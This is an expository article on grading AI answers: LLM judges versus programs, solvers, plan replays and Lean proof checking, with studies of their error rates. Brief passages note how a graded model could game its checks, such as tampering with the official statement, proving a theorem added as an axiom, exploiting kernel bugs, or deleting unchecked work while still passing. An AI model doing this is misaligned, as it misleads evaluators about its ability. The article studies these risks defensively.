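The judge worked mainly from screenshots. It read the agent's record of its reasoning and actions, chose the steps most likely to matter, and looked at the screenshots from those steps. It could also request more screenshots. The programs read the application's own data, including saved files and settings databases.

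In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two neighbouring cells, but typed both words into one. The screenshot looks almost right, especially if the grid lines are thin. A program that reads the workbook finds both words in one cell and nothing in the other. In another case, the agent worked in a terminal, a window for typed commands. An error message and a missing output file proved that it had failed, but a screenshot shows only the part of the log that is on screen.

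Much of the judge's disadvantage therefore came from the evidence it had, not necessarily from poor reasoning. A judge given the workbook's contents as text might have noticed the empty cell, but the study did not test this.

The comparison also favoured the programs in two ways. Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks that programs could not fully check, such as those that depend on whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right boxes. They had also debugged the programs. Before debugging, the programs agreed with people on 85.2% of the 120 tasks, only slightly more than the judge did.

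The final programs outperformed language models as judges, but they owe some of their accuracy to a language model that helped debug them. Wei and colleagues compared the programs' verdicts with the model's on 450 simpler practice tasks and found that they disagreed on 159. They attributed 76 of these disagreements to faults in the programs and repaired 68. In one practice task, an agent had correctly tagged three photographs in darktable, a photo editor. The program wrongly marked four of the ten checks as failed because it looked for the tags in the wrong database file, while the language model correctly passed all ten.

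The paper does not name the judge model, so its 79% can't be tied to a particular generation of models. The main figures also count wrong passes and wrong fails together. Both published examples involve failed attempts that could be mistaken for successes, as did the most common errors by judges of computer tasks in *OSReward*.

### Three gradings of the same plans

A judge can give different verdicts on the same plans. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which language models translate a request into PDDL, a formal language for describing the possible actions, the starting situation and the goal. A conventional planning program then looks for a plan, and a language model translates the result back into English. They compared this system with language models that wrote plans directly, using GPT-5-mini to judge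 whether each plan matched the answer key.

In a revised version of the paper, La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade the same GPT-5.4 results three times. The table shows the success rates from the main experiment and the gap in percentage points between the highest and lowest rates in the repeated gradings.

| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | Gap between gradings | GPT-5.4 with planning program | Gap between gradings |
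|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 6.0 | 90.0% | 10.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 10.0 | 100% | 0 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 6.0 | 100% | 0 |
| Obfuscated logistics | 7.3% | 7.0 | 100% | 0 |
| Calendar scheduling | 82.9% | 5.2 | 85.3% | 2.0 |
| Meeting planning | 85.3% | 12.0 | 81.3% | 8.0 |
| Trip planning | 5.3% | 2.0 | 3.3% | 6.0 |

With 50 problems per task, a 12-point gap means at least six plans got a different verdict. The number may be higher, because changes from pass to fail cancel out changes from fail to pass.

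The average gap was 6.8 points for GPT-5.4 alone and 3.7 with the planning program. The whole difference comes from three tasks on which every plan from the program passed every time. On the other four tasks, the gap averaged 6.3 points for GPT-5.4 alone and 6.5 with the program, so the lower overall average doesn't show that the judge was steadier on the program's plans.

Variation of this size doesn't affect the result for depots, where the planning program raised the success rate by almost 70 points. In meeting planning, GPT-5.4 alone appeared to beat the full system by 4 points, but regrading the same plans could move either score by more than that.

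The repeated gradings can't show which verdicts were right. The judge had an answer key, but a problem can have several valid plans, and some keys were ambiguous.

### Can a model check its own plans?

If a model could reliably check its own plans, it could correct them without a separate grader. La Malfa and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati as showing that language models without outside tools reasoned unreliably about their own planning decisions. They also cite work from the same research group, published between 2022 and 2024, which found that language models planned poorly alone but notably better with help from programs that apply formal rules.

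Some newer models are much better planners. In La Malfa and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash, working without a planning program, solved 97% to 99% of the problems in each of the first four tasks in the table. These tasks come from PlanBench, a benchmark that Kambhampati's group designed to expose weaknesses in planning. GPT-5-mini averaged 77% on them. GPT-5.4 averaged only 28%, which is surprisingly low for a newer and larger model, perhaps because it ran with little or no built-in reasoning.

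These results measure how well models write plans, not how well they check them. Models that plan better should also check plans better, because judges do worst on questions they cannot answer. But a model that has just written a wrong plan may repeat its mistake when it checks the plan. High success rates also leave few wrong plans on which to test self-checking. The improvement in planning therefore suggests that the old pessimism about self-checking is outdated, but it does not show how often a current model would notice its own errors.

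### A lenient judge at a Polish law exam

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o as a judge with the official committee for the National Appeal Chamber exam. Three models each wrote a decision in the same dispute over a public contract. The committee marked the decisions out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. The researchers then gave GPT-4o the decisions, the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

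Each cell in the table gives the committee's mark first and GPT-4o's second.

| Criterion | GPT-4.1's decision | Claude 4 Sonnet's decision | Bielik 2.6's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the decision (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
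| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

All three decisions failed the exam, but GPT-4o would have passed them all comfortably. The largest disagreement was over legal provisions. Claude cited articles that do not exist, and Bielik, a small Polish model, mostly repeated provisions from the exam question. GPT-4o gave each decision 28 of the 30 marks. Its prompt contained the correct analysis, so lack of a reference can't explain the error.

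Subtracting a fixed amount from GPT-4o's generous marks would not have corrected them, because they barely distinguished the decisions. GPT-4o's best and worst marks were only 5 points apart, compared with 29 for the committee, and it ranked Claude above GPT-4.1, while the committee ranked them the other way round.

GPT-4o's marks for structure are especially hard to defend. Bielik's decision lacked a complete header and signatures, and it was dated before the appeal it decided, an error a short program could have caught. The committee gave the decision 1 mark out of 20, and GPT-4o gave it 15.

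Three answers to one case are a very small sample, and GPT-4o was already more than a year old. The committee's zeros for legal provisions also seem harsh, since another examiner might have given some credit for relevant citations. But a little partial credit would not come close to justifying a score of 28 out of 30.

### Close to the human average in German law

In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) tested a newer judge on German law and got much better results. German law students learn to analyse a case by stating the rule to be examined, defining its terms, applying them to the facts and drawing a conclusion. The researchers' marking scheme follows these four steps and has ten headings, worth 100 points in total. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, marked each answer using this scheme and a reference solution.

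To check the judge, Nagl and colleagues chose three solutions to each of 15 cases: one by a person working without AI, one by a person using AI, and one by a language model. Three blind reviewers marked each of the 45 solutions.

On average, GPT-5.4-mini's marks were 0.01 points below the reviewers', partly because its errors cancelled out. On a typical solution, the judge's mark was 10.8 points above or below the reviewers' average. When the marks were converted to pass or fail, Cohen's kappa was 0.60.

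The reviewers also disagreed with each other, with an average gap of 23.9 points between the highest and lowest of their three marks for the same solution. If the marks are roughly normally distributed, a fourth reviewer's mark would typically be about 13 points from the average of the other three. By that estimate, the judge was at least as close to the reviewers' average as a fourth reviewer would have been.

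The judge's marks correlated less strongly with the reviewers' on model-written solutions (0.64) than on human-written ones (0.76). For marks on whether the result was correct, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.76. There were only 15 model-written solutions, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

A second test showed a sharper drop. It compared GPT-5.4-mini with each of five blind reviewers, using the case writer's mark as the standard and making some allowance in the model's favour. GPT-5.4-mini matched or beat three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions, but none on model-written ones. All six judge models in the study did worse on model-written solutions.

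That pattern is less conclusive than it sounds, because all six judges marked the same few solutions. The test also requires statistical evidence that the judge matches a reviewer, which is harder to get from a smaller sample. Still, the possibility matters for benchmarks, because nearly all their answers come from models, and a judge that performs well on students' essays may not perform as well on those answers.

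The Polish and German results conflict less than they seem to. GPT-5.4-mini is a much newer model than GPT-4o, and its marking scheme broke the legal reasoning into more parts. All the Polish answers were written by models, the kind of answer the German judge had trouble with. The studies differed in too many ways to show which difference mattered most.

### Judges that see violations everywhere

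Leniency is not the only way for a judge to fail. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, examined whether an AI flight-booking agent followed 20 company rules in a simulated airline. Programs checked 16 of the rules. For the other four, the researchers used an LLM judge together with evidence from the agent's actions. These rules required the agent to:

- mention premium options when they were available;
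- suggest a return flight when appropriate;
- get explicit confirmation before making or changing a booking;
- keep internal pricing codes secret.

Two authors labelled 208 cases under these four rules and disagreed on one. The table compares the judge with their shared verdict on the other 207.

| | People found a violation | People found no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge found a violation | 38 | 121 |
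| Judge found no violation | 4 | 44 |

The judge flagged 77% of the cases, while the people flagged 20%. It missed only four violations, a false acceptance rate of 9.5%, but its false rejection rate was 73%. It agreed with the people on 39.6% of cases, whereas a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with them on about 80%. Kappa was 0.08, which is close to chance.

In a separate check on 50 conversations, the judge gave the same label on repeated calls more than 90% of the time, so repeating the judgments would not have revealed the problem.

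The judge did worst on the confirmation rule, where none of its flags were correct. The rule applies only when the agent is about to book, hold, cancel or change something, which the agent rarely did. The judge probably flagged conversations for lacking a confirmation that the rule did not yet require. A program can avoid this mistake by first checking whether the agent tried to take one of these actions. The judge's flags were more accurate for the rule about premium options, but only 65% were correct.

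The prompt may have contributed to the error. It told the judge to act as an auditor of the agent and to give a verdict followed by a one-sentence reason. A model without built-in reasoning would have had to decide before working through the evidence, but the paper does not identify the judge model. The cases also came from tests designed to provoke violations, which may have produced more borderline behaviour than ordinary customers would. Whatever its cause, the error had consequences, because Mishra and colleagues had used the judge's verdicts in training another model.

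*Beyond Case Law*, a paper on fire-safety regulations in South Korea, shows a milder form of strictness. Members of the public had sent questions to the National Fire Agency, and its official replies served as reference answers. GPT-4o answered the questions and then judged its own answers, which two of the authors also checked.

| | People accepted | People rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 61.2% | 0.9% |
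| Judge rejected | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge rated GPT-4o right 62.1% of the time, while humans rated it right 72.0% of the time. The judge was also GPT-4o, so any tendency to favour familiar text was too weak to offset its strictness.

Some of that strictness came from the prompt, which told the judge to accept an answer only if it was factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive" compared with the official reply. That fits its rejections of accurate but unspecific answers. But the paper's review of individual cases also found that when the official reply was short, the judge tended to penalise answers that gave more detail. In both situations, the judge seems to have treated the official reply as a template to match instead of evidence about what was true.

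The rare wrong acceptances had a different cause. Although the judge was strict about matching the reference, it sometimes passed a general answer that left out a necessary detail, such as the role of the Ministry of National Defense.

### Which tasks make judges lenient, and which make them strict?

Judges tend to be lenient when an answer looks complete and the error is hard to see. The text in the wrong spreadsheet cell and the nonexistent articles of Polish law are errors of this kind. To find them, a judge has to check a source such as the underlying file or the statute. The problem is worse for long answers marked under many headings, because fluent writing can earn points under each heading, while a fatal error loses points under only one or two.

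Judges tend to be strict when they have to spot omissions. Any answer leaves out a great deal, so a judge will always find something missing and must then decide whether the rules required it. This is especially difficult when a rule applies only under certain conditions, as with the airline's confirmation rule. A short official answer causes a similar problem because anything that differs from it can look like an error.

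A judge given a correct reference can still be too generous or too harsh. GPT-4o had one in both the Polish and Korean studies, but was far too generous in the Polish study and somewhat too harsh in the Korean one. In the Polish study, it had to mark a long legal decision by connecting the correct analysis to particular faults in the text, while the Korean task was to give a single verdict on whether an answer matched an official reply.

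These patterns are still hypotheses, because none of the studies changed one feature of the task while keeping the judge and prompt the same. Prompt wording may matter as much as the task, as it did for judges of olympiad proofs.

A judge can also make both errors in the same task. Suppose the organiser of the four talks adds a rule that any timetable with D first must include a warning about an early start. The judge might pass A, C, D, B, which breaks the rules, because its explanation is persuasive. It might also fail C, A, D, B for lacking the warning, although none is needed because D is third.

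## What can grade rule-constrained answers without a judge?

A program can grade an answer without a judge once someone has written the task's rules in a form a computer can apply. A pass shows only that the answer satisfies those written rules. Writing them may take one line containing the right answer for an arithmetic question, but it can take thousands of lines of definitions for a theorem in advanced algebra.

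### Soundness and completeness

A grader is sound if it never passes a wrong answer (a false acceptance rate of zero) and complete if it never fails a correct one (a false rejection rate of zero). Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program that fails every answer is sound and one that passes every answer is complete.

When a grader can't avoid both accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones, its users have to decide which error is worse. Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests programs for checking mathematical proofs, ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid proofs they reject. A grader can also decline to give a verdict. The checker "vow-lean-kernel" does this whenever a proof uses features it doesn't yet support, according to its Lean Kernel Arena page. Such a grader can still avoid accepting wrong answers, and a person or an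 LLM judge can review whatever it declined.

### Matching a final answer

The simplest method uses a program to compare the final answer with a stored one. The program finds the answer in the text, converts it into a mathematical expression, subtracts the stored answer and simplifies the difference. If the difference is zero, the two answers are equal. For example, if the stored answer is x² + 2x + 1, the program accepts (x + 1)², which a character-by-character comparison would reject.

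For polynomials, this procedure always determines whether two expressions are equivalent. No program can do so for every expression that mixes sines, exponentials and absolute values, so a grader that never accepts a wrong answer must sometimes decline to decide or mark an equivalent answer wrong.

A pass doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound, and it depends on the stored answer being right and on how the program finds the answer in the text. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model recognised 27% of true theorems under a strict reading of its outputs and 86% under a permissive one. Matching also works poorly for tasks with several correct answers, such as the timetable for the four talks.

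### Testing every stated rule

Instead of storing a correct timetable, a grader can store the organiser's rules. This short Python program does so for the four talks:

```python
RULES = {
    "A must come before B": lambda slot: slot["A"] < slot["B"],
    "C may not be in slot 2": lambda slot: slot["C"] != 2,
    "B may not come directly after A": lambda slot: slot["B"] != slot["A"] + 1,
    "D may not be last": lambda slot: slot["D"] != 4,
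}

def broken_rules(order):
    if sorted(order) != ["A", "B", "C", "D"]:
        return ["each talk must appear exactly once"]
    slot = {talk: number for number, talk in enumerate(order, start=1)}
    return [rule for rule, test in RULES.items() if not test(slot)]
```

The upper part pairs each rule with a test on slot numbers. The lower part records each talk's slot, runs the four tests and lists the rules that failed. The answer passes if the list is empty.

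| Order | Rules broken | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, D, B | C may not be in slot 2 | Fail |
| A, D, B, C | None | Pass |
| A, D, C, B | None | Pass |
| C, A, D, B | None | Pass |
| D, A, C, B | None | Pass |

The program also fails the other 19 possible orders, so it is both sound and complete for these rules.

One line of the program checks that each talk appears exactly once, a rule the organiser never wrote down. Without that line, the program would pass A, D, B, C, C. A person would reject that timetable without being told to, but a program tests only the rules it contains. A timetable can also pass without being a good one. If the speaker for talk D can't arrive before noon and no rule mentions it, the program can still pass a timetable that puts D first.

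### Replaying a plan

Whether a step in a plan is possible depends on what the earlier steps did, so a grader has to simulate the plan. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) does this for puzzles in which an agent stacks blocks, delivers packages or does household chores. Its problems are written in PDDL, a formal planning language, so someone must specify the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires and changes.

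The puzzles add rules about the whole course of the plan. For example, something must stay true throughout, become true at some point, or happen before something else. A compiler builds these rules into the actions and the goal, so that an ordinary replay also tests them. The grader then works as follows:

1. It sets the simulated world to the starting situation.
2. It reads the next action. If the action is not in the required format, the grader substitutes the permitted action with the most similar spelling.
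3. It tests whether the action is possible and allowed in the current situation. If not, it returns "invalid". Otherwise it updates the situation and goes on to the next action.
4. After the last action, it tests whether the plan has reached the goal. If not, it returns "invalid".
5. It compares the number of actions with the length of the shortest valid plan, and returns "suboptimal" if the plan is longer and "optimal" if it is not.

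In one puzzle, an agent moves through a grid of rooms to reach a red ball. A green door must stay locked, and at some point after the agent has been in room 1, a purple box must be in room 3. The shortest plan has 4 actions without these rules and 14 with them. The replay rejects plans from three models. In the plan from OpenAI's o3, the agent picks up the box while not facing it. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet's plan, the agent drops the box in front of a door, where there is no space for it. DeepSeek-R1's plan ignores the rule about the box.

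A "valid" verdict guarantees that the plan works in the simulated world, which may leave out things that matter in the real one. An "optimal" verdict takes much more work because it requires knowing the length of the shortest plan. Mantenoglou and colleagues find this length with a conventional planning program when they create each puzzle.

The substitution in step 2 is a weak point, because the grader may replay a plan that the model did not write. This hardly mattered for GPT-5, which needed substitutions in at most 3% of its plans in any reported setting. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed them in 96% of its plans for one box-pushing puzzle with ten rules.

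A replay can also be limited to checking whether each step is possible. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) uses about 250 lines of Python to screen plans for a simulated household robot, taking 0.008 milliseconds per plan. If a plan has the robot take a potato out of a fridge that is still closed, the program stops at that step and outputs the broken rule. When the researchers used it to block faulty steps, the share of remaining steps that the simulator reported as successful rose by up to 11 percentage points. This is good evidence that the rules match the simulator, since the program doesn't use the simulator's reports. However, the program would pass an empty plan, because it doesn't check whether a plan achieves anything.

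### Inspecting the finished work

When an AI agent edits a spreadsheet or changes a setting, a grader can examine the result without replaying the agent's steps. Wei and colleagues built programs that do this for 33 desktop applications, and the programs agreed with people more often than an LLM judge did. Someone must first describe the desired end state as a list of checks, such as "this cell contains alpha".

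The agent starts on a fresh copy of the computer. After it stops, the system tries to save any open work, because a check on a file can't find unsaved changes. The checks then read whichever source is most reliable for that application. These sources include files, databases, a web browser's debugging interface, and the programming interface of the LibreOffice office suite.

A pass guarantees that the computer was in the described state when the checks ran. The checks don't depend on how the agent got there, so the researchers could use the same tasks to compare agents that click through windows with one that types commands. But the grader also misses any damage that no check covers. An agent could fill in the right cells, delete another worksheet, and still pass.

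The score also depends on how the grader combines the checks. GPT-5.4 passed an average of 88.4% of the checks per task but fully completed only 68.3% of the tasks. The lower figure is usually more relevant for rule-constrained tasks, because a timetable that obeys three of four rules is still wrong.

### Running tests on code

A test suite is a set of examples of what a program should do, each with an input and the expected result. The grader runs the submitted program on every input, preferably on an isolated machine, and compares its results with the expected ones.

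Passing its tests guarantees only that a program gives the right results on the tested inputs. A program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year would pass tests for 2023, 2024 and 2026 but be wrong about 2100. Speed, security and readability also go unchecked unless someone writes tests for them.

When a program has few possible inputs, such as the 24 orders of four talks, tests can cover all of them. Most programs have too many inputs for this, so certainty requires a proof. The website of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, gives the example of a program that searches for a number in a sorted list of numbers. The accompanying theorem is that, for every such list, if the search finds nothing, the number is not in the part of the list searched.

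### Asking a solver

A constraint solver looks for values that satisfy every condition it is given. It can also check whether a claim holds in every possible case by looking for a case where it is false.

Suppose a model claims that the organiser of the four talks could drop the rule about D without changing which timetables are valid. To check this, a programmer gives the solver the other three rules and the condition that D is last. Any order the solver finds would refute the claim. There is none, so the claim is correct. With D last, A and B would have to take slots 1 and 3 to keep a talk between them, which would force C into slot 2.

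A solver's result is only as reliable as the translation of the claim into conditions, and on hard problems the solver may run out of time or return "unknown". Computer-algebra programs can similarly check claims about equations and algebraic structures.

In October 2026, Zouak and colleagues used both kinds of tool to grade counterexamples in undergraduate mathematics. They took 6,748 theorems, removed one condition at a time, and kept 4,707 of the resulting claims, which were supposed to be false. The model under test must supply a counterexample to each claim as one line of Python. Each claim has its own checking program, which passes the counterexample only if tests show that it meets every remaining condition and violates the conclusion.

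One of the theorems is that if a, b and ab are all non-squares, then √a + √b satisfies a polynomial equation of degree four with rational coefficients, and none of lower degree. Without the condition on a, the theorem would fail for a = 1 and b = 2, because 1 + √2 satisfies the degree-two equation x² − 2x − 1 = 0.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, wrote the checking programs, but they grade answers without a language model. Zouak and colleagues argue that this confines the model's mistakes to a stage that people can audit once, whereas an LLM judge can make a new mistake on every answer. The programs take a median of 132 milliseconds to reach a verdict.

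One of the researchers audited 177 of the programs' verdicts on model-written answers and found 173 (97.7%) correct. The programs passed 2 of the 76 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 2.6%, and failed 2 of the 101 correct ones, a false rejection rate of 2.0%. These rates are low, but they come from a small sample and depend on one person's judgment.

Zouak and colleagues report that they traced none of the four errors to a faulty checking program, which is hard to accept. One program passed a "counterexample" that did not violate the conclusion, even though the program was supposed to test for that. In another case, the claim was still true without the missing condition, so no counterexample could exist. Yet the researchers used only claims for which Gemini's own counterexample had passed the checking program. If the audit is right about this claim, its program had already accepted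 a wrong answer.

The programs rely on heuristics and finite simplifications, so they are not strictly sound or complete. The method also doesn't extend to fields such as topology, where the tools can't test the conditions.

Solvers can check part of an argument written in prose, but a language model usually has to translate each answer first. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a model turned an AI agent's explanations of computer code into formal statements, and a solver tested whether the required conclusion followed from them. The solver confirmed the agent's reasoning about 13 of 20 known bugs, and caught 6 of the agent's 8 wrong verdicts on whether two pieces of code were equivalent.

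The method does not check whether the agent's statements about the code are true. Sistla and colleagues leave that to future work. In one of their examples, the agent assumed from the names of two functions, "has_value" and "IsEmpty", that they always return opposite results. The method could accept a valid argument that rests on a false assumption of this kind.

### Checking a formal proof in Lean

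A formal proof is one that a computer can check down to the basic rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean as the most popular system for formal proofs among mathematicians. A user writes both the theorem and its proof in Lean's language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Proofs can build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems that Lean has already checked.

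The method now works on a very large scale. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified a proof of that famous conjecture about prime numbers, 17 million lines long, one day after its release in November 2026. The communities applied four criteria, which also suit much smaller proofs:

1. The formal statement matches the theorem that people have in mind.
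2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The code proves that statement and not a different one.
4. Proof checkers accept the proof.

The kernel can't establish the first of these. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the blog post that set out the criteria, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The faulty version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but no proof would compile because it is false. A misstatement that happens to be true and easy to prove is more dangerous to a benchmark, because a model can pass by proving a theorem that nobody asked about.

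A person who knows Lean can usually spot such mistakes in a short statement, but they are much harder to spot in a long one. A recent formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the crucial ones carefully. It helps if experts settle the statement before anyone attempts the proof. Loeffler and Stoll published a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof appeared.

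Code attached to a paper may not prove the paper's main result. Xena counts 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but describing those papers as "checked in Lean" would mislead readers.

The tool Comparator automates the third criterion. The grader supplies a file with the official statement and a list of permitted axioms, the assumptions a proof may use without proving them. Without such a list, an author could add the desired theorem as an axiom. According to Comparator's documentation, a pass guarantees that the submission proves the official statement, uses only the permitted axioms and passes the kernel's check. The documentation also warns against compiling the submission before running Comparator, because the submission's code could tamper with the official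 statement.

This guarantee assumes that the kernel has no relevant bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers in 2026, as AI models became very good at finding them. The usual precaution is to run the proof through several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. He had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

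Lean can't grade a proof written in ordinary language until someone translates it into a formal language. Translation used to be prohibitively slow. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

Fast translation does not fully solve the problem for proof benchmarks, because a capable translator may fill a gap in the original proof. Lean would then correctly accept the formal proof even though the written one should fail. The theorem in an olympiad problem is already known to be true, so a successful translation may show little about the student's or model's own argument. A failed translation is also ambiguous, because the translator may have made the mistake. A benchmark can avoid both problems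 by asking for the proof in Lean from the start, but it then tests a model's ability to write formal proofs rather than its ability to explain a proof to people.

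## How do deterministic graders go wrong?

A deterministic grader can read the wrong part of an answer, reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, rely on a wrong answer key or test too little. A grader that checks only the final answer also can't detect invalid reasoning. Benchmark builders have documented all of these faults, and one of them lowered a model's score on a set of puzzles by 44 percentage points.

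### Reading the wrong part of an answer

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested how many rules a language model can obey at the same time. Fifteen models wrote short texts under 1 to 12 rules, such as a ban on one letter or a fixed number of paragraphs. A program checked whether each text followed its rules, without using an LLM judge.

In an earlier version of the test, the grading programs read the whole response, which penalised models for commenting on their own work. A model could write an essay without the letter "j" and then fail because it added a note saying it had avoided "j". Such notes caused 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on the forbidden-letter rule. An audit of about 56,000 failed checks found problems with 5,733 of them, and 65% of these problems came from notes.

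To prevent this, Vasileva told the models to put their answer between two tags and had the programs score only the text between them. But some models quoted the instruction about the tags before they answered, and the code scored the quotation because it took the first tagged text it found. This bug affected at least 7,581 scored results. The corrected code takes the last tagged text instead.

An LLM judge helped find the bug. Claude Opus 4.6 regraded 10 to 20 near misses from each of nine groups of rules, and Vasileva confirmed the errors by hand. The sample included at most 180 of the 223,643 failed checks, but it could expose a fault in thousands of results because the code made the same mistake whenever a model quoted the instruction.

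The same check exposed a fault in the grading of logic puzzles, where models had to give the solution as a block of structured data in curly brackets. The code read everything from the first opening bracket to the last closing one, so it rejected responses with two such blocks. It wrongly failed 1,051 solutions, 19% of all failures on these puzzles. Fixing this fault would raise DeepSeek V4 Pro's pass rate on them from 15% to 59%. Another piece of code treated tables and bullet lists as sentences. Vasileva fixed both faults and rescored the answers, but left another fault in the code that reads ordered lists. That fault accounted for about 27% of the sampled failures on an ordering task.

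Claude saw only failures, so its check could reveal correct answers that the programs had rejected but not wrong answers that they had passed.

The programs still have trouble when a model leaves out the tags, because they then score the whole response, including any reasoning in it. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in only 47% of its responses. It ranked third of the 15 models by the share of responses that obeyed every rule but eleventh by the share of individual rules obeyed, and Vasileva attributes this mismatch to the missing tags. It is fair to count a missing tag as a failure to follow instructions, but it should not affect a check on the number of paragraphs.

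### Rejecting a correct answer in another form

The program that graded Vasileva's logic puzzles rejected correct solutions because it accepted only one per puzzle, while 106 of the 189 puzzles had several. In one puzzle, the clues did not settle whether Alice had the cat and Carol the fish or the other way round. Each puzzle has only 36 possible answers, so a program can easily try them all and accept any that fits the clues.

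The same mathematical answer can be written in many forms. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used programs that compare a model's final answer with a stored one. The table shows the share of correct answers from a DeepSeek reasoning model that each program rejected. The first four columns of figures are for sets of mathematics questions, and the last is for a broader set that includes physics and finance.

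| Program | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Broader set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Hugging Face | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

The programs rarely made the opposite mistake. At least 98% of the answers they passed were correct.

Huang and colleagues report that rule-based programs reject 14% of correct answers on average. That figure matches the mathematics average for just one of the three programs, Verl's, which mostly compares strings of characters. The other two interpret mathematical notation and rejected 7% to 8% on average.

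The program rejected the model's answer of 45° when the stored answer was π/4, which is the same angle. In another case, the stored answer used the symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 items from n, while the model wrote out the equivalent formula, n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. A programmer can add a rule for each of these cases, but no list of rules will cover every form an answer might take.

This study used an LLM judge, GPT-4o, as the standard for whether an answer matched the stored one. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000 (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93). GPT-4o only had to decide whether two short answers meant the same thing, which is much easier than marking a proof.

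False rejections are a bigger problem for stronger models. Huang and colleagues found that the Hugging Face program rejected about 8% of correct answers from two reasoning models, and a smaller share from weaker models. They explain that only strong models solve the hardest questions, whose answers are the most difficult to match. In principle, this could reverse a ranking. Suppose the program passes no wrong answers, but rejects 14% of the correct answers from a model that is right 90% of the time and 2% of those from a model that is right 80% of the time. The stronger model would score 77.4% and the weaker one 78.4%.

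The program can also misread the stored answer. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that converting a stored answer into a mathematical expression can change it. It adds that Math-Verify, the Hugging Face program, may misgrade problems with more than one answer.

### Errors in the answer key

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Models submit a short Python function that returns their answer, and they get one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* web page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

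A corrected version followed on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The errors affected 128 of the 300 problems in the three easier tiers and 19 of the 50 in the hardest one.

The errors had pushed scores down. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that model rankings were similar on the corrected version but scores were "higher across the board". Wrong answer keys would be expected to lower scores, because a wrong key always fails a correct answer but passes a wrong one only if it happens to match the key. If all 147 faulty problems had had wrong keys, a perfect model would have scored 58%. The real ceiling may have been higher, because Epoch AI does not say how many of the errors made the key wrong. The old scores were therefore reasonable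 for comparing models but a poor measure of how much of the mathematics they could do.

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) reports similar corrections to a set of research-level questions written by 49 mathematicians. Language models reviewed the questions and flagged 16 possible mathematical problems, and as a result 12 questions were revised and 3 removed. The mathematicians later corrected four more answers, changing three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given. The project used LLM judges to compare the models' answers with the key, but errors in a key lead to wrong grades whether a judge or a program makes the comparison.

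Using models to find errors in an answer key can introduce bias. In Leipzig, the authors rechecked the questions that no model had solved. This is sensible, but it mostly finds errors that had lowered scores. If the models and the key share a mistake, the wrong answer is marked correct and nobody has a reason to check it.

Some answer keys depend on a convention that the question may not make clear. Natural Plan, a Google benchmark of everyday planning tasks, includes trips through several cities and counts the day of a flight as a day in both cities. Three days in Rome followed by three in Oslo therefore take five days, not six. A model that counts the flight day for only one city could get almost every trip wrong.

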